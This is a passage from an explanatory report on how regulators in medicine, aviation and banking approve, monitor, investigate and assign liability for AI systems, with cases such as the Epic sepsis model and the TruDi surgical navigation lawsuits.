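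The FDA can approve such a plan without understanding how the retrained model works, but the plan's value depends on its tests. Suppose the maker tries 20 retrained versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). The plan should therefore require new test cases for the version the maker chooses. If the device depends on another company's language model, the maker also needs a contract that prevents the supplier from replacing the model before the tests are complete.

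### Software outside the FDA's review

Some medical software needs no authorisation at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies a 2016 law that removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
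3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

According to the DocNotes blog's *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), software that checks for drug interactions or lists possible diagnoses can qualify for the exemption, but software that detects sepsis or a stroke from real-time data cannot. An app that advises patients directly does not meet the third condition, though the FDA may choose not to act against it.

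The FDA's 2022 guidance generally required exempt software to offer several options, partly because a single answer may encourage automation bias. The agency relaxed this position in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA calls this enforcement discretion, meaning that the product may still legally be a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements. Critics of the older guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had complained that its limits had no basis in the statute and held back useful software.

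Exempting simple tools is reasonable because the FDA could not usefully review every dose calculator. The fourth condition is a weaker safeguard for language models. Physicians in the CORA study could read the system's sources, but wrong advice still misled many of them when a source seemed to support it. The hospital may be the only institution that tests whether doctors notice exempt software's mistakes, so it should run that test before buying the software.

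### Stricter checks where failure is worse

Aviation regulators approve software as part of the aircraft or equipment that contains it. Engineers first work out what would happen if each function failed, and the worst plausible effect determines how thoroughly they must check the software. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that American and European regulators accept, software whose failure could cause a catastrophe has to meet 71 objectives, and somebody other than the author has to check 30 of them. Software whose failure would have only a minor effect has to meet 26, and software with no effect on safety has to meet none. The developer must be able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

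For the most critical software, testers also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if an aircraft's brakes engage only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, three tests are enough: one where both conditions are true, one where only the first is true, and one where only the second is true.

A neural network can pass these tests even though they show little about its behaviour. The code that runs it mostly repeats the same multiplications, so a handful of images may exercise every line. The network's behaviour depends on its numerical settings. No engineer wrote these to satisfy a particular requirement, so nobody can point to the settings that carry out a requirement such as "find the runway".

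Researchers can sometimes prove that a small network behaves safely. In 2017, Guy Katz and his colleagues checked 45 experimental networks designed to prevent collisions between aircraft. Each had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 processing units. They proved that several networks would always obey certain rules, and found a case where one network broke a rule. The method becomes much harder to use as networks grow. It is also hard to apply to networks that interpret camera images, because each image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers and nobody has a mathematical definition of a runway that covers every such image.

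Even ordinary software can escape proper assessment if it changes late in development. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first limited it to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing, did not know about the change. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS. MCAS did not use machine learning, and engineers could read its code, but regulators can ask for new evidence about a change only if they know about it.

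### Proposals for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to supplement checks on code with checks on the data, the training and the resulting behaviour. A developer would have to show that the system works safely within a *declared operational domain*, the set of conditions in which it may operate. In a 2026 paper, EASA says the evidence it expects includes robustness testing, controls on how developers select and label data, and performance monitoring. It also wants configuration control, so that everyone knows which version is flying.

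For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, the domain might be daylight, paved runways and visibility of at least 5 kilometres. The developer would have to collect images that cover these conditions, test the system on images it has not seen, and make it warn the pilot when fog reduces visibility below 5 kilometres. Covering the domain is hard because conditions combine. Five conditions with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, and the developer may have overlooked other relevant conditions.

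EASA published a proposal along these lines in November 2025, meant to keep aviation as safe as it is now and to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the first one's general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

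In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA separated "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A fixed model is much closer to what aviation regulators already know how to approve, because the aircraft flies with the version engineers tested. The FAA also proposed gaining experience with lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. The roadmap sets a direction but no certification requirements.

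### Banks approve their own models

A bank usually needs no permission from a regulator to use a new model for deciding who gets a loan. It approves the model itself, and government examiners may later ask how it did so. From 2011, large American banks followed *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued that year by the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

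The two agencies wanted every model to face "effective challenge" from people with the skill to find its faults, no stake in its approval, and enough influence to get it changed. Before using a model, a bank should have such people examine the model's design and data. If they found serious deficiencies, the bank should restrict the model tightly until it had fixed them, or reject it. The bank also had to keep an inventory of all its models, listing each one's purpose and any restrictions on its use. It had to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change.

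Validators also compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default. The bank should then expect about 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the number will fall between roughly 173 and 227 95% of the time. If 260 borrowers default, the bank has to find out whether the model is wrong. A recession can push many borrowers into default together, so the true range is wider than this.

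Two other banking practices would also suit hospitals. The agencies advised banks that revised a model to run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with real outcomes. They also told banks to study cases where staff overruled a model. If the staff were usually right, the model probably needed revision.

The guidance let banks examine vendors' models without seeing the code. A bank could vary the inputs to see how the output changed, compare the results with another model's, and track outcomes among its own customers. It also needed a plan in case it lost the vendor.

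Self-assessment has a weakness because the validators work for the company that wants to use the model. In early 2012, JPMorgan approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio, and the measured risk fell by about half. The bank's investigation found that staff ran the model through spreadsheets they updated by hand, one of which divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The reviewers had approved the model despite inadequate testing. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The faulty model did not cause all of this loss, but it understated the risk while the losses grew.

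### Looser guidance and the gap for newer AI

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April 2026 with the OCC and a third banking regulator, replaced the 2011 guidance. It keeps effective challenge, inventories and validation, but gives banks more freedom. The agencies no longer ask banks to review every model at least once a year, and a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it considers suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

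They also excluded generative AI, which includes language models, and AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. They called these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. The guidance therefore covered a simple statistical model for setting card limits but not an AI agent that could move customers' money. Banks still had to control such agents under their general duties. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that in October American regulators were asking banks how they limited their agents, recorded the agents' decisions and could shut them down.

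In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these newer systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new name for AI. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative levels of risk, which depend mainly on how much harm a system could do and how freely it can act. By this measure, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may look for narrow permissions, limits on how fast a system can act, and a tested way to stop it. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

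The OCC's approach uses the same reasoning as aviation's assurance levels but is far less binding. An aircraft maker cannot sell a design until the regulator accepts its evidence, whereas a bank can deploy an agent and learn at its next examination that the controls were too weak. That may be tolerable if the agent drafts letters, but it is harder to defend if the agent can close accounts or refuse loans to thousands of people between examinations.

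### The European Union's mixture

The EU's AI Act combines features of all three sectors. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. These duties have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

Who checks compliance depends on the use. The developer of a credit-scoring system assesses it itself, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. The developer's duties are binding, unlike the 2026 guidance for American banks, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. If a medical device needs independent assessment, an organisation designated by a national authority, called a *notified body*, also checks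 it against the AI requirements. Aviation keeps its own approval system, and EASA is writing the AI requirements into it.

The Act also requires a developer that makes a substantial modification to assess the system again, unless it specified the change in its first assessment. This exception closely resembles the FDA's change control plans. However, a credit-scoring company both writes such a plan and judges whether it is adequate. Authorities can demand the company's documents and order it to withdraw the system, but they might not investigate until somebody complains.

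### Could AI hold a clinician's licence?

Device authorisation suits a system with one task, whereas a doctor's licence covers nearly the whole of medicine, including diseases the doctor has never seen. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman and colleagues therefore asked whether US states should license autonomous clinical AI in a similar way. A system might have to pass examinations, work under supervision and keep to a defined scope of practice, and it could lose its licence if it performed badly. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system.

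Licensing has advantages for systems that do many things. Supervised practice would produce evidence from real patients, as it does in Utah, and a board could narrow a system's scope without banning it. A licence would also give patients and doctors somewhere to take complaints about clinical judgement, which device regulators seldom assess case by case.

Exams are the weakest part of the analogy with AI. A medical student who passes has spent years with patients, and examiners can assume she knows many simple things they never ask about. A language model may pass the same exam, perhaps because similar questions appeared in its training text, and then make a mistake no student would make. An exam for AI would need unpublished cases, misleading records, and patients who leave out important facts.

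A licence also belongs to one person, who usually changes slowly, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight. The board would therefore have to license a particular version and decide which updates need a new examination. Slow discipline is also more dangerous when a system handles many cases. If a board takes six months to act on a complaint, a doctor with 20 patients a day may see about 2,200 more people, while a system with 10,000 cases a day would handle about 1.8 million.

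The threat of losing a licence deters a doctor because she cares about her career. For software, the penalties have to fall on the company, which could otherwise submit a slightly different version under a new name. State boards may also lack the staff to test software, and the 50 boards could reach different decisions about the same model. The bill requires both state permission and FDA authorisation, which is more promising than a licence alone because the FDA could examine the product while the state decided how much supervision it needed in practice.

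### Which methods transfer?

Most of these methods suit a fixed model that reads one kind of X-ray, because it is similar enough to older products. They work less well for a model that can answer almost any question and that its supplier keeps updating. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC recognises part of this problem in its framework: validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its supplier changes it.

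| Difference | What transfers to AI | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or changing products | Approval of a specific version; change plans with tests agreed in advance; running old and new versions side by side | An approval that stays valid for years, whatever the supplier changes |
| Defined or open-ended uses | A stated intended use or operational domain; stricter evidence where failure would do more harm | Tests that cover every important condition when users can ask for almost anything |
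| Independent regulators or self-assessment | Validators with the power to block a model; inventories; limits on use | Trust in the developer's or user's own approval where errors could cause serious harm |

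## How are failures found and investigated after deployment?

Regulators authorise a system on evidence gathered before it is widely used. Finding later failures depends on *post-market surveillance*, the collection of evidence on a product's safety after it has gone into use. This can be hard to do for an AI system.

### Why failures stay hidden

Institutions often learn late whether an AI output was correct. If screening software misses a cancer, the patient may not have symptoms for another two years. Sometimes they never learn, as when a bank refuses a loan and can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Acting on an output can also remove the evidence of whether it was correct. If an alert warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a doctor gives antibiotics in time, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, which makes a useful alert look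 like a false alarm.

Kasneci and Kasneci add that many wrong outputs look like ordinary work, and that a failure can be spread over several components. One program might misread a referral letter, another summarise it and a third put the patient in the wrong queue. The patient would wait months too long, yet each program's log would look normal. If nobody told her that AI read the letter, she would also have no reason to complain about AI.

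A model's performance can change even when the model does not, which is called *drift*. The mix of patients may change, which a hospital can see in the model's input data. The same symptoms may also come to indicate a different disease, which the hospital can discover only by checking outcomes. Covid-19 caused both changes in the spring of 2020. At 24 American hospitals, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). Some of the extra alerts were probably correct, since severe Covid can cause sepsis.

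### The Epic Sepsis Model

That model came from Epic, a company that supplies electronic patient records, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 stays at their hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts concerned a patient with sepsis.

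Doctors had already acted on most of the cases that Epic's sepsis model found. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic had claimed in its documents that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, but Wong and colleagues measured 63%. Epic objected that they had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

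One input to the model was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. With that input, a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. A later Michigan study, published in 2024, used data from before Epic changed the model and excluded every prediction made after a doctor had ordered a blood culture. On the remaining predictions, when a patient with sepsis was compared with one without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score only 53% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

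In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company stopped using antibiotic orders as an input, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 67% figure describes the version Epic replaced, so a hospital using the new one has to measure its performance again. The Michigan team found the fault by comparing the model's alerts with what happened to the patients, which did not require understanding how the model worked. Any of the other hospitals could have made the same comparison years earlier.

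### A monitoring programme

A hospital that wants to check for failures routinely needs a *baseline*, a record of how the system performed at the start. Suppose a hospital with 2,000 patients a month runs a sepsis model for three months and stores its alerts without showing them to staff, so that the alerts cannot influence treatment. Clinicians then check the patients' records. Each month, about 100 patients develop sepsis, and the model raises 300 alerts, which correctly flag 70 of those patients. The hospital records these figures, the model's version, the definition of sepsis and the normal range of each input.

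Once the alerts go live, false alarms are easy to count because staff see every alert. The 30 missed cases are harder to find because they are among the 1,700 patients who had no alert. The hospital therefore has clinicians read a random sample of those patients' records each month. A sample of 340 will contain about 6 missed cases on average, so six months of samples will contain about 36, enough to estimate the number of missed cases to within about a third. Using doctors' recorded diagnoses instead would be cheaper, but it would leave out patients whom both the doctors and the model missed.

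The hospital also has to examine subgroups. Suppose 10 of the 100 monthly cases occur in chemotherapy patients, and after an update the model misses 7 of them instead of 3. The average number of missed cases in the sample would rise only from 6 to 6.8, and nobody would notice. For a small group at high risk, the hospital can read every record instead of a sample. But if it tests ten groups, each with a 5% chance of a false warning, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. A warning about one group is therefore a reason to check more of that group's records before drawing a conclusion.

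The hospital should set alarm thresholds before the results come in. If it investigates whenever the monthly sample contains 12 or more missed cases, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every four years. If the true number of missed cases has doubled, the alarm has about a 54% chance of going off in any given month and a 90% chance of going off within three months. By then the model will have missed about 90 more patients than it would have at the old rate, so the hospital also needs faster signals, such as the daily number of alerts or the share of blood results that are missing. These would have revealed the Covid problem within days, though they cannot show whether an alert is right.

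Finally, the hospital should name a person, and a deputy for nights and holidays, who can suspend the system without first persuading the vendor or the department that bought it. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after Covid had changed its mix of patients. A suspension should also start a search for patients already affected by the system's errors.

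### Reporting to somebody outside

One hospital may see a rare failure only once, so it can recognise a pattern only if hospitals share their incidents. Airlines learned this in autumn 1974, when a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, exists largely because of that crash. The table compares it with three compulsory schemes.

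| Scheme | Who reports | How soon | What the public sees | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, voluntarily | Within 10 days to gain protection from a penalty | Reports without identifying details | Whatever people choose not to report; any reliable rate |
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers; hospitals, for deaths and serious injuries | Manufacturers within 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action; hospitals within 10 working days | Redacted reports in a database | How often people used the device; what part AI played |
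| US crash reports for automated driving | Manufacturers and operators | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for minor crashes of driverless cars (rules from June 2025) | Data on each crash, sometimes without the description | Miles driven; crashes the company never hears about |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The Act requires no public register of incidents | Near misses; harm to health from medical devices, which falls under device law |

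ASRS encourages reports by protecting the people who file them. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report, and the aviation regulator does not use it for enforcement. A pilot who reports an accidental violation in time can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Because pilots choose what to report, the reports cannot show how common an error is, but a single good report can be enough to reveal a hazard.

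The surgeon Zain Khalpey wants something similar for medical AI. In *The AI Adverse Event Problem Nobody Is Talking About*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, he describes an operation in which a navigation screen showed a clear path while he felt resistance. He stopped, checked with live X-ray imaging, and found that the screen was wrong. He argues that the lessons from such near misses stay private, and he proposes a confidential, mandatory registry. Confidentiality is more useful than the mandate, because nobody can enforce a duty to report a near miss that only the surgeon knows about.

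Companies that must report failures have something to lose, and their reports can be late or incomplete. Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and his colleagues examined about 4.4 million reports that device manufacturers sent to the FDA from 2019 to 2022. The manufacturers sent 71% of them within 30 days of learning of the event but took more than six months to send 9%. Many of the rest lacked a usable date.

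A company can also file a report on time but omit important facts. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the road safety regulator left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine.

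Article 73 of the AI Act will take practical effect only when the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. A serious incident includes a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in a welfare system can count as well as physical injury. But the reporting deadline depends on when the developer learns of the incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. A hospital or agency that notices a serious incident has to tell the developer. If neither can tell whether the AI contributed, the authority may never learn of the incident.

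### What recalls and injury reports can show

In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of the roughly 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

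That is a reason to watch new devices closely, but part of the difference may be because many of the AI devices had only recently gone on sale. If a device has been on sale for only ten months, any recall it has had was an early one. Recalls are also often software corrections that leave the product in use, and a company may have more of them because it looks harder for faults.

Reports of injuries and malfunctions are harder to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may have concerned problems such as a broken cable, or AI errors that the reporter did not recognise. In a 2024 study, Jessica Handley and her colleagues read 429 such reports. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108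 of them, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell.

The FDA's reporting forms are part of the problem. Boris Babic and other researchers concluded in 2025 that the agency's reporting system cannot properly assess the safety of AI devices. Its categories for death, injury and malfunction are poorly suited to a model that has slowly become less accurate for one group of patients. No single patient's injury would show the decline, and the device would still be working as its maker built it.

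### The TruDi case

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. According to the company, the new software recognises parts of the anatomy and finds the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

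Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters has counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since then. These reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025, most of them allegedly after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

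Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in June 2022, alleges that TruDi misled her surgeon and that he injured a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her swelling brain room, and more than a year later she still had trouble walking without a brace. Donna Fernihough had a stroke the day of her operation in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

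The rise in reports does not by itself show that operations with TruDi became riskier. There were eight reports in about three years and 100 in the next four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly number. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the risk per operation did not change, but the FDA's reports do not include the number of operations. The agency may also receive several reports of one event. Khalpey writes that trends in the FDA's data appear to corroborate the pattern that journalists found, but the journalists found it in the same data, so the trends are not independent evidence.

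The alleged errors mostly concern where an instrument was, but Acclarent described the AI features as identifying anatomy and planning a path. A wrong position could come from the AI, but also from the instrument tracking, a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, or how the team set up the equipment. The same surgeon performed both operations, which makes it even harder to separate these causes by comparing the two cases.

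Before suing, Ralph asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions and hand over documents, because she feared that a federal court would otherwise dismiss her claim at once for lack of detail. Acclarent argued that she had already learned enough from her surgeon and from the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, as the Texas Court of Appeals recounts in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024). The trial court sided with her, but in June 2024 the appeals court told it to withdraw its order. It found that she had not shown why questioning the company before the suit was necessary, according to HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case*.

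Disputes over documents continued after the suits began. In February 2026, a federal judge in Fort Worth told the parties in what appears to be Fernihough's case to try to settle their evidence dispute themselves, as Mealey's reported in *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). On 21 September, another Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of documents, according to the Arabic-language article *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* in Asharq Al-Awsat. That ruling concerned access to evidence, and the court did not find that TruDi had injured anyone.

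The public also learned about the case slowly. *Incident 1436* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, dates Ralph's operation to 23 June 2022 and the Reuters report to 9 February 2026. Editors created the entry seven weeks after that report. By then, more than three and a half years had passed since the operation. During that time, other surgeons could have used a warning if the system was at fault, or reassurance if it was not.

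### How to investigate an opaque system

Investigators first need to preserve the evidence. They need the exact version of the software, its settings, all its inputs, its output, and what the user saw on the screen, which may differ from the output. For a language model, they also need the developer's instructions and any documents the model retrieved. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that systems log the evidence behind each action, how uncertain the system was, and the rule that authorised the action. Asharq Al-Awsat advises hospitals to write access to such records into the purchase contract. Article 73 of the AI Act will require developers to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

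She then replays the case by running the same version of the system on the same inputs. If the wrong output recurs, she can experiment on it. If it doesn't, either the record was missing something or the system's answers vary. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so one correct replay proves little. A model that wrongly renews a prescription 30% of the time will get a single replay right 70% of the time, but has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.7¹⁰).

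Next the investigator changes one input at a time. In a case like TruDi's, she could feed the recorded scan and tracking signals into the system with the AI features on and then off. If the instrument appears in the same wrong place both times, the AI features did not cause the wrong position, though they might still have suggested a bad path. Some changes produce cases that could never occur, such as a newborn with forty years of medical history, and how the system handles them may be irrelevant. If an explanation fits one case, she should also test it on others. For example, if she suspects that the system ignores drugs stopped in hospital, she should find fifty other patients in the same situation, count how many the system gets wrong, and warn those at risk.

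An investigator who examined only the model would miss problems with the data it receives and mistakes in how people use it. In a 2023 study, David Lyell and his colleagues analysed 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Most involved problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, rather than with the algorithm. Mistakes in how people used the devices were much rarer but about four times as likely to cause harm.

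Macrae gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Unreliable sensor data made the autopilot disconnect, as its designers intended, leaving control to pilots who had little experience of flying manually at high altitude. An AI system that passes a hard case to a doctor who has lost practice could fail in the same way. Macrae would also want investigators to ask who decided how many false alarms to accept for each missed case, on what evidence, and whether that balance suited the hospital using the system.

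### Who should investigate?

The manufacturer usually knows the product best and can start investigating the same day, but it also has a stake in what the investigation finds. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the others to problems with how data was displayed, but a display problem can still leave a doctor unaware of an abnormal rhythm that the algorithm detected. Medtronic may well be right about the cause, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, and nobody outside the company can check its conclusions.

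In aviation, investigators who neither made the product nor approved it examine serious accidents. In the United States this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can demand evidence but cannot punish anyone or impose rules. It also investigated the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018. The car, run by Uber, detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The human operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the immediate cause, but it also criticised Uber's weak safety assessment and supervision of its operators, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing, which an inquiry meant only to find a culprit could have missed.

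Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a similar board for algorithms in 2016. Such a board would have to publish urgent warnings before its final report, because an AI developer might replace its model several times during an investigation as long as the Uber one, which took 20 months. It would also need people who understand the technology, and government has struggled to keep them. Insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left after cuts began in early 2025. The health department says that the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards and is recruiting.

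Khalpey thinks surgeons should lead the oversight of surgical AI because they bear the final responsibility for the patient. That responsibility justifies including them but not putting them in charge, since an investigation may have to examine a surgeon's own decisions. Surgeons may also have financial conflicts of interest. The surgeon in the two TruDi lawsuits received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024. Such payments are legal and common, and they do not show that he did anything wrong, but an independent investigator should not have financial ties of this kind.

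The people closest to an error often know most about it, and they answer more candidly when investigators promise not to blame anyone. But injured patients may reasonably want more than candour. Aviation deals with this by keeping accident investigations separate from the proceedings of courts and regulators. American law, for example, bars the NTSB's conclusions about an accident from lawsuits for damages. Health services could do the same by protecting what staff tell investigators but publishing the findings, and by denying protection to anyone who knowingly hid a danger.

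An independent body could not investigate every wrong output, so hospitals and developers can handle most incidents themselves, provided they report the results. Outside investigators should take over when someone has died or been seriously injured, when the same failure appears at several institutions, or when the developer's account cannot be checked. They would need legal power to obtain the software and its logs within days, before the next update replaces them.

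## Who answers for the harm, and how is it put right?

An investigation can find the cause of an injury without settling who should pay for it. Suppose a 58-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray. The hospital's AI system marks the image as normal, and the radiologist, who can see this result, agrees. Fourteen months later, another doctor diagnoses lung cancer that has spread, and a specialist who re-examines the X-ray sees a small tumour. The man could sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer, but he would have to prove something different against each.

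### One missed tumour, three defendants

He would sue the radiologist for *negligence*. He would have to show that she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist and that this harmed him. Competent radiologists also miss some tumours, so the miss alone does not prove negligence, but hindsight may help him. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out, and are then reluctant to excuse a specialist who missed it.

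The radiologist probably can't reduce her liability much by arguing that the AI missed the tumour too. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) found that American courts have generally been reluctant to reduce doctors' liability when a drug company gave inadequate warnings, and that many would not excuse malpractice when a technician or an equipment maker had made a mistake. Few courts had ruled on AI by then, but by analogy, these rulings suggest that a doctor who accepts a wrong output will be liable for it as if the error were her own.

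If the hospital employs the radiologist, it usually has to pay for her negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. The hospital can also be negligent itself, by failing to vet the software or train the staff. Maliha and colleagues give the example of a hospital with mostly elderly patients that buys a blood-pressure algorithm trained on young, healthy people. The man with the cough might discover that the hospital never tested its system on images from the portable X-ray machine it used for him.

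California has made such claims easier. Since January 2026, state law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The lawyers Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write that newer state laws set ground rules for AI in clinical care, and that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will have to answer for the AI's behaviour.

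The developer is the hardest of the three to sue in the United States. The patient can claim that the product's design was faulty or its warnings inadequate, but in many states he must show that a safer design was feasible. That is difficult with a neural network, since no engineer chose the settings that made it miss the tumour. Courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product. Maliha and colleagues contrast two rulings. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how its error messages and failure caused his injuries. Another upheld a jury's award against a developer whose software made a catheter keep burning heart tissue. This uncertainty gives patients a reason to sue the doctor and the hospital instead.

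### When nobody can prove the cause

Opacity makes it hard to prove that a fault caused a particular injury. Suppose a sound version of the software would miss 80 of 1,000 tumours, and a faulty update misses those 80 and 20 more. The fault has harmed 20 patients, but each of the 100 whose tumours were missed can show only a 20% chance of being one of them. Civil courts normally require a probability above 50%. If all 100 sue with no other evidence, they all lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 20 additional misses. On statistics alone, they could win only if the update had more than doubled the number of misses.

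A patient can overcome this problem if somebody runs the old version on his X-ray. If that version finds the tumour, he is one of the 20. His case may therefore depend on whether the developer kept the old version and whether a court will order the test.

He also has to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. In *Gregg v Scott*, an English case, a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. In 2005, the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two because he probably would not have been cured even without the delay. Some American states would have compensated him for the lost chance. That rule is fairer to individual patients and gives hospitals a better incentive. Without it, they can delay diagnosing the sickest patients and pay nothing.

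### Europe's new product liability rules

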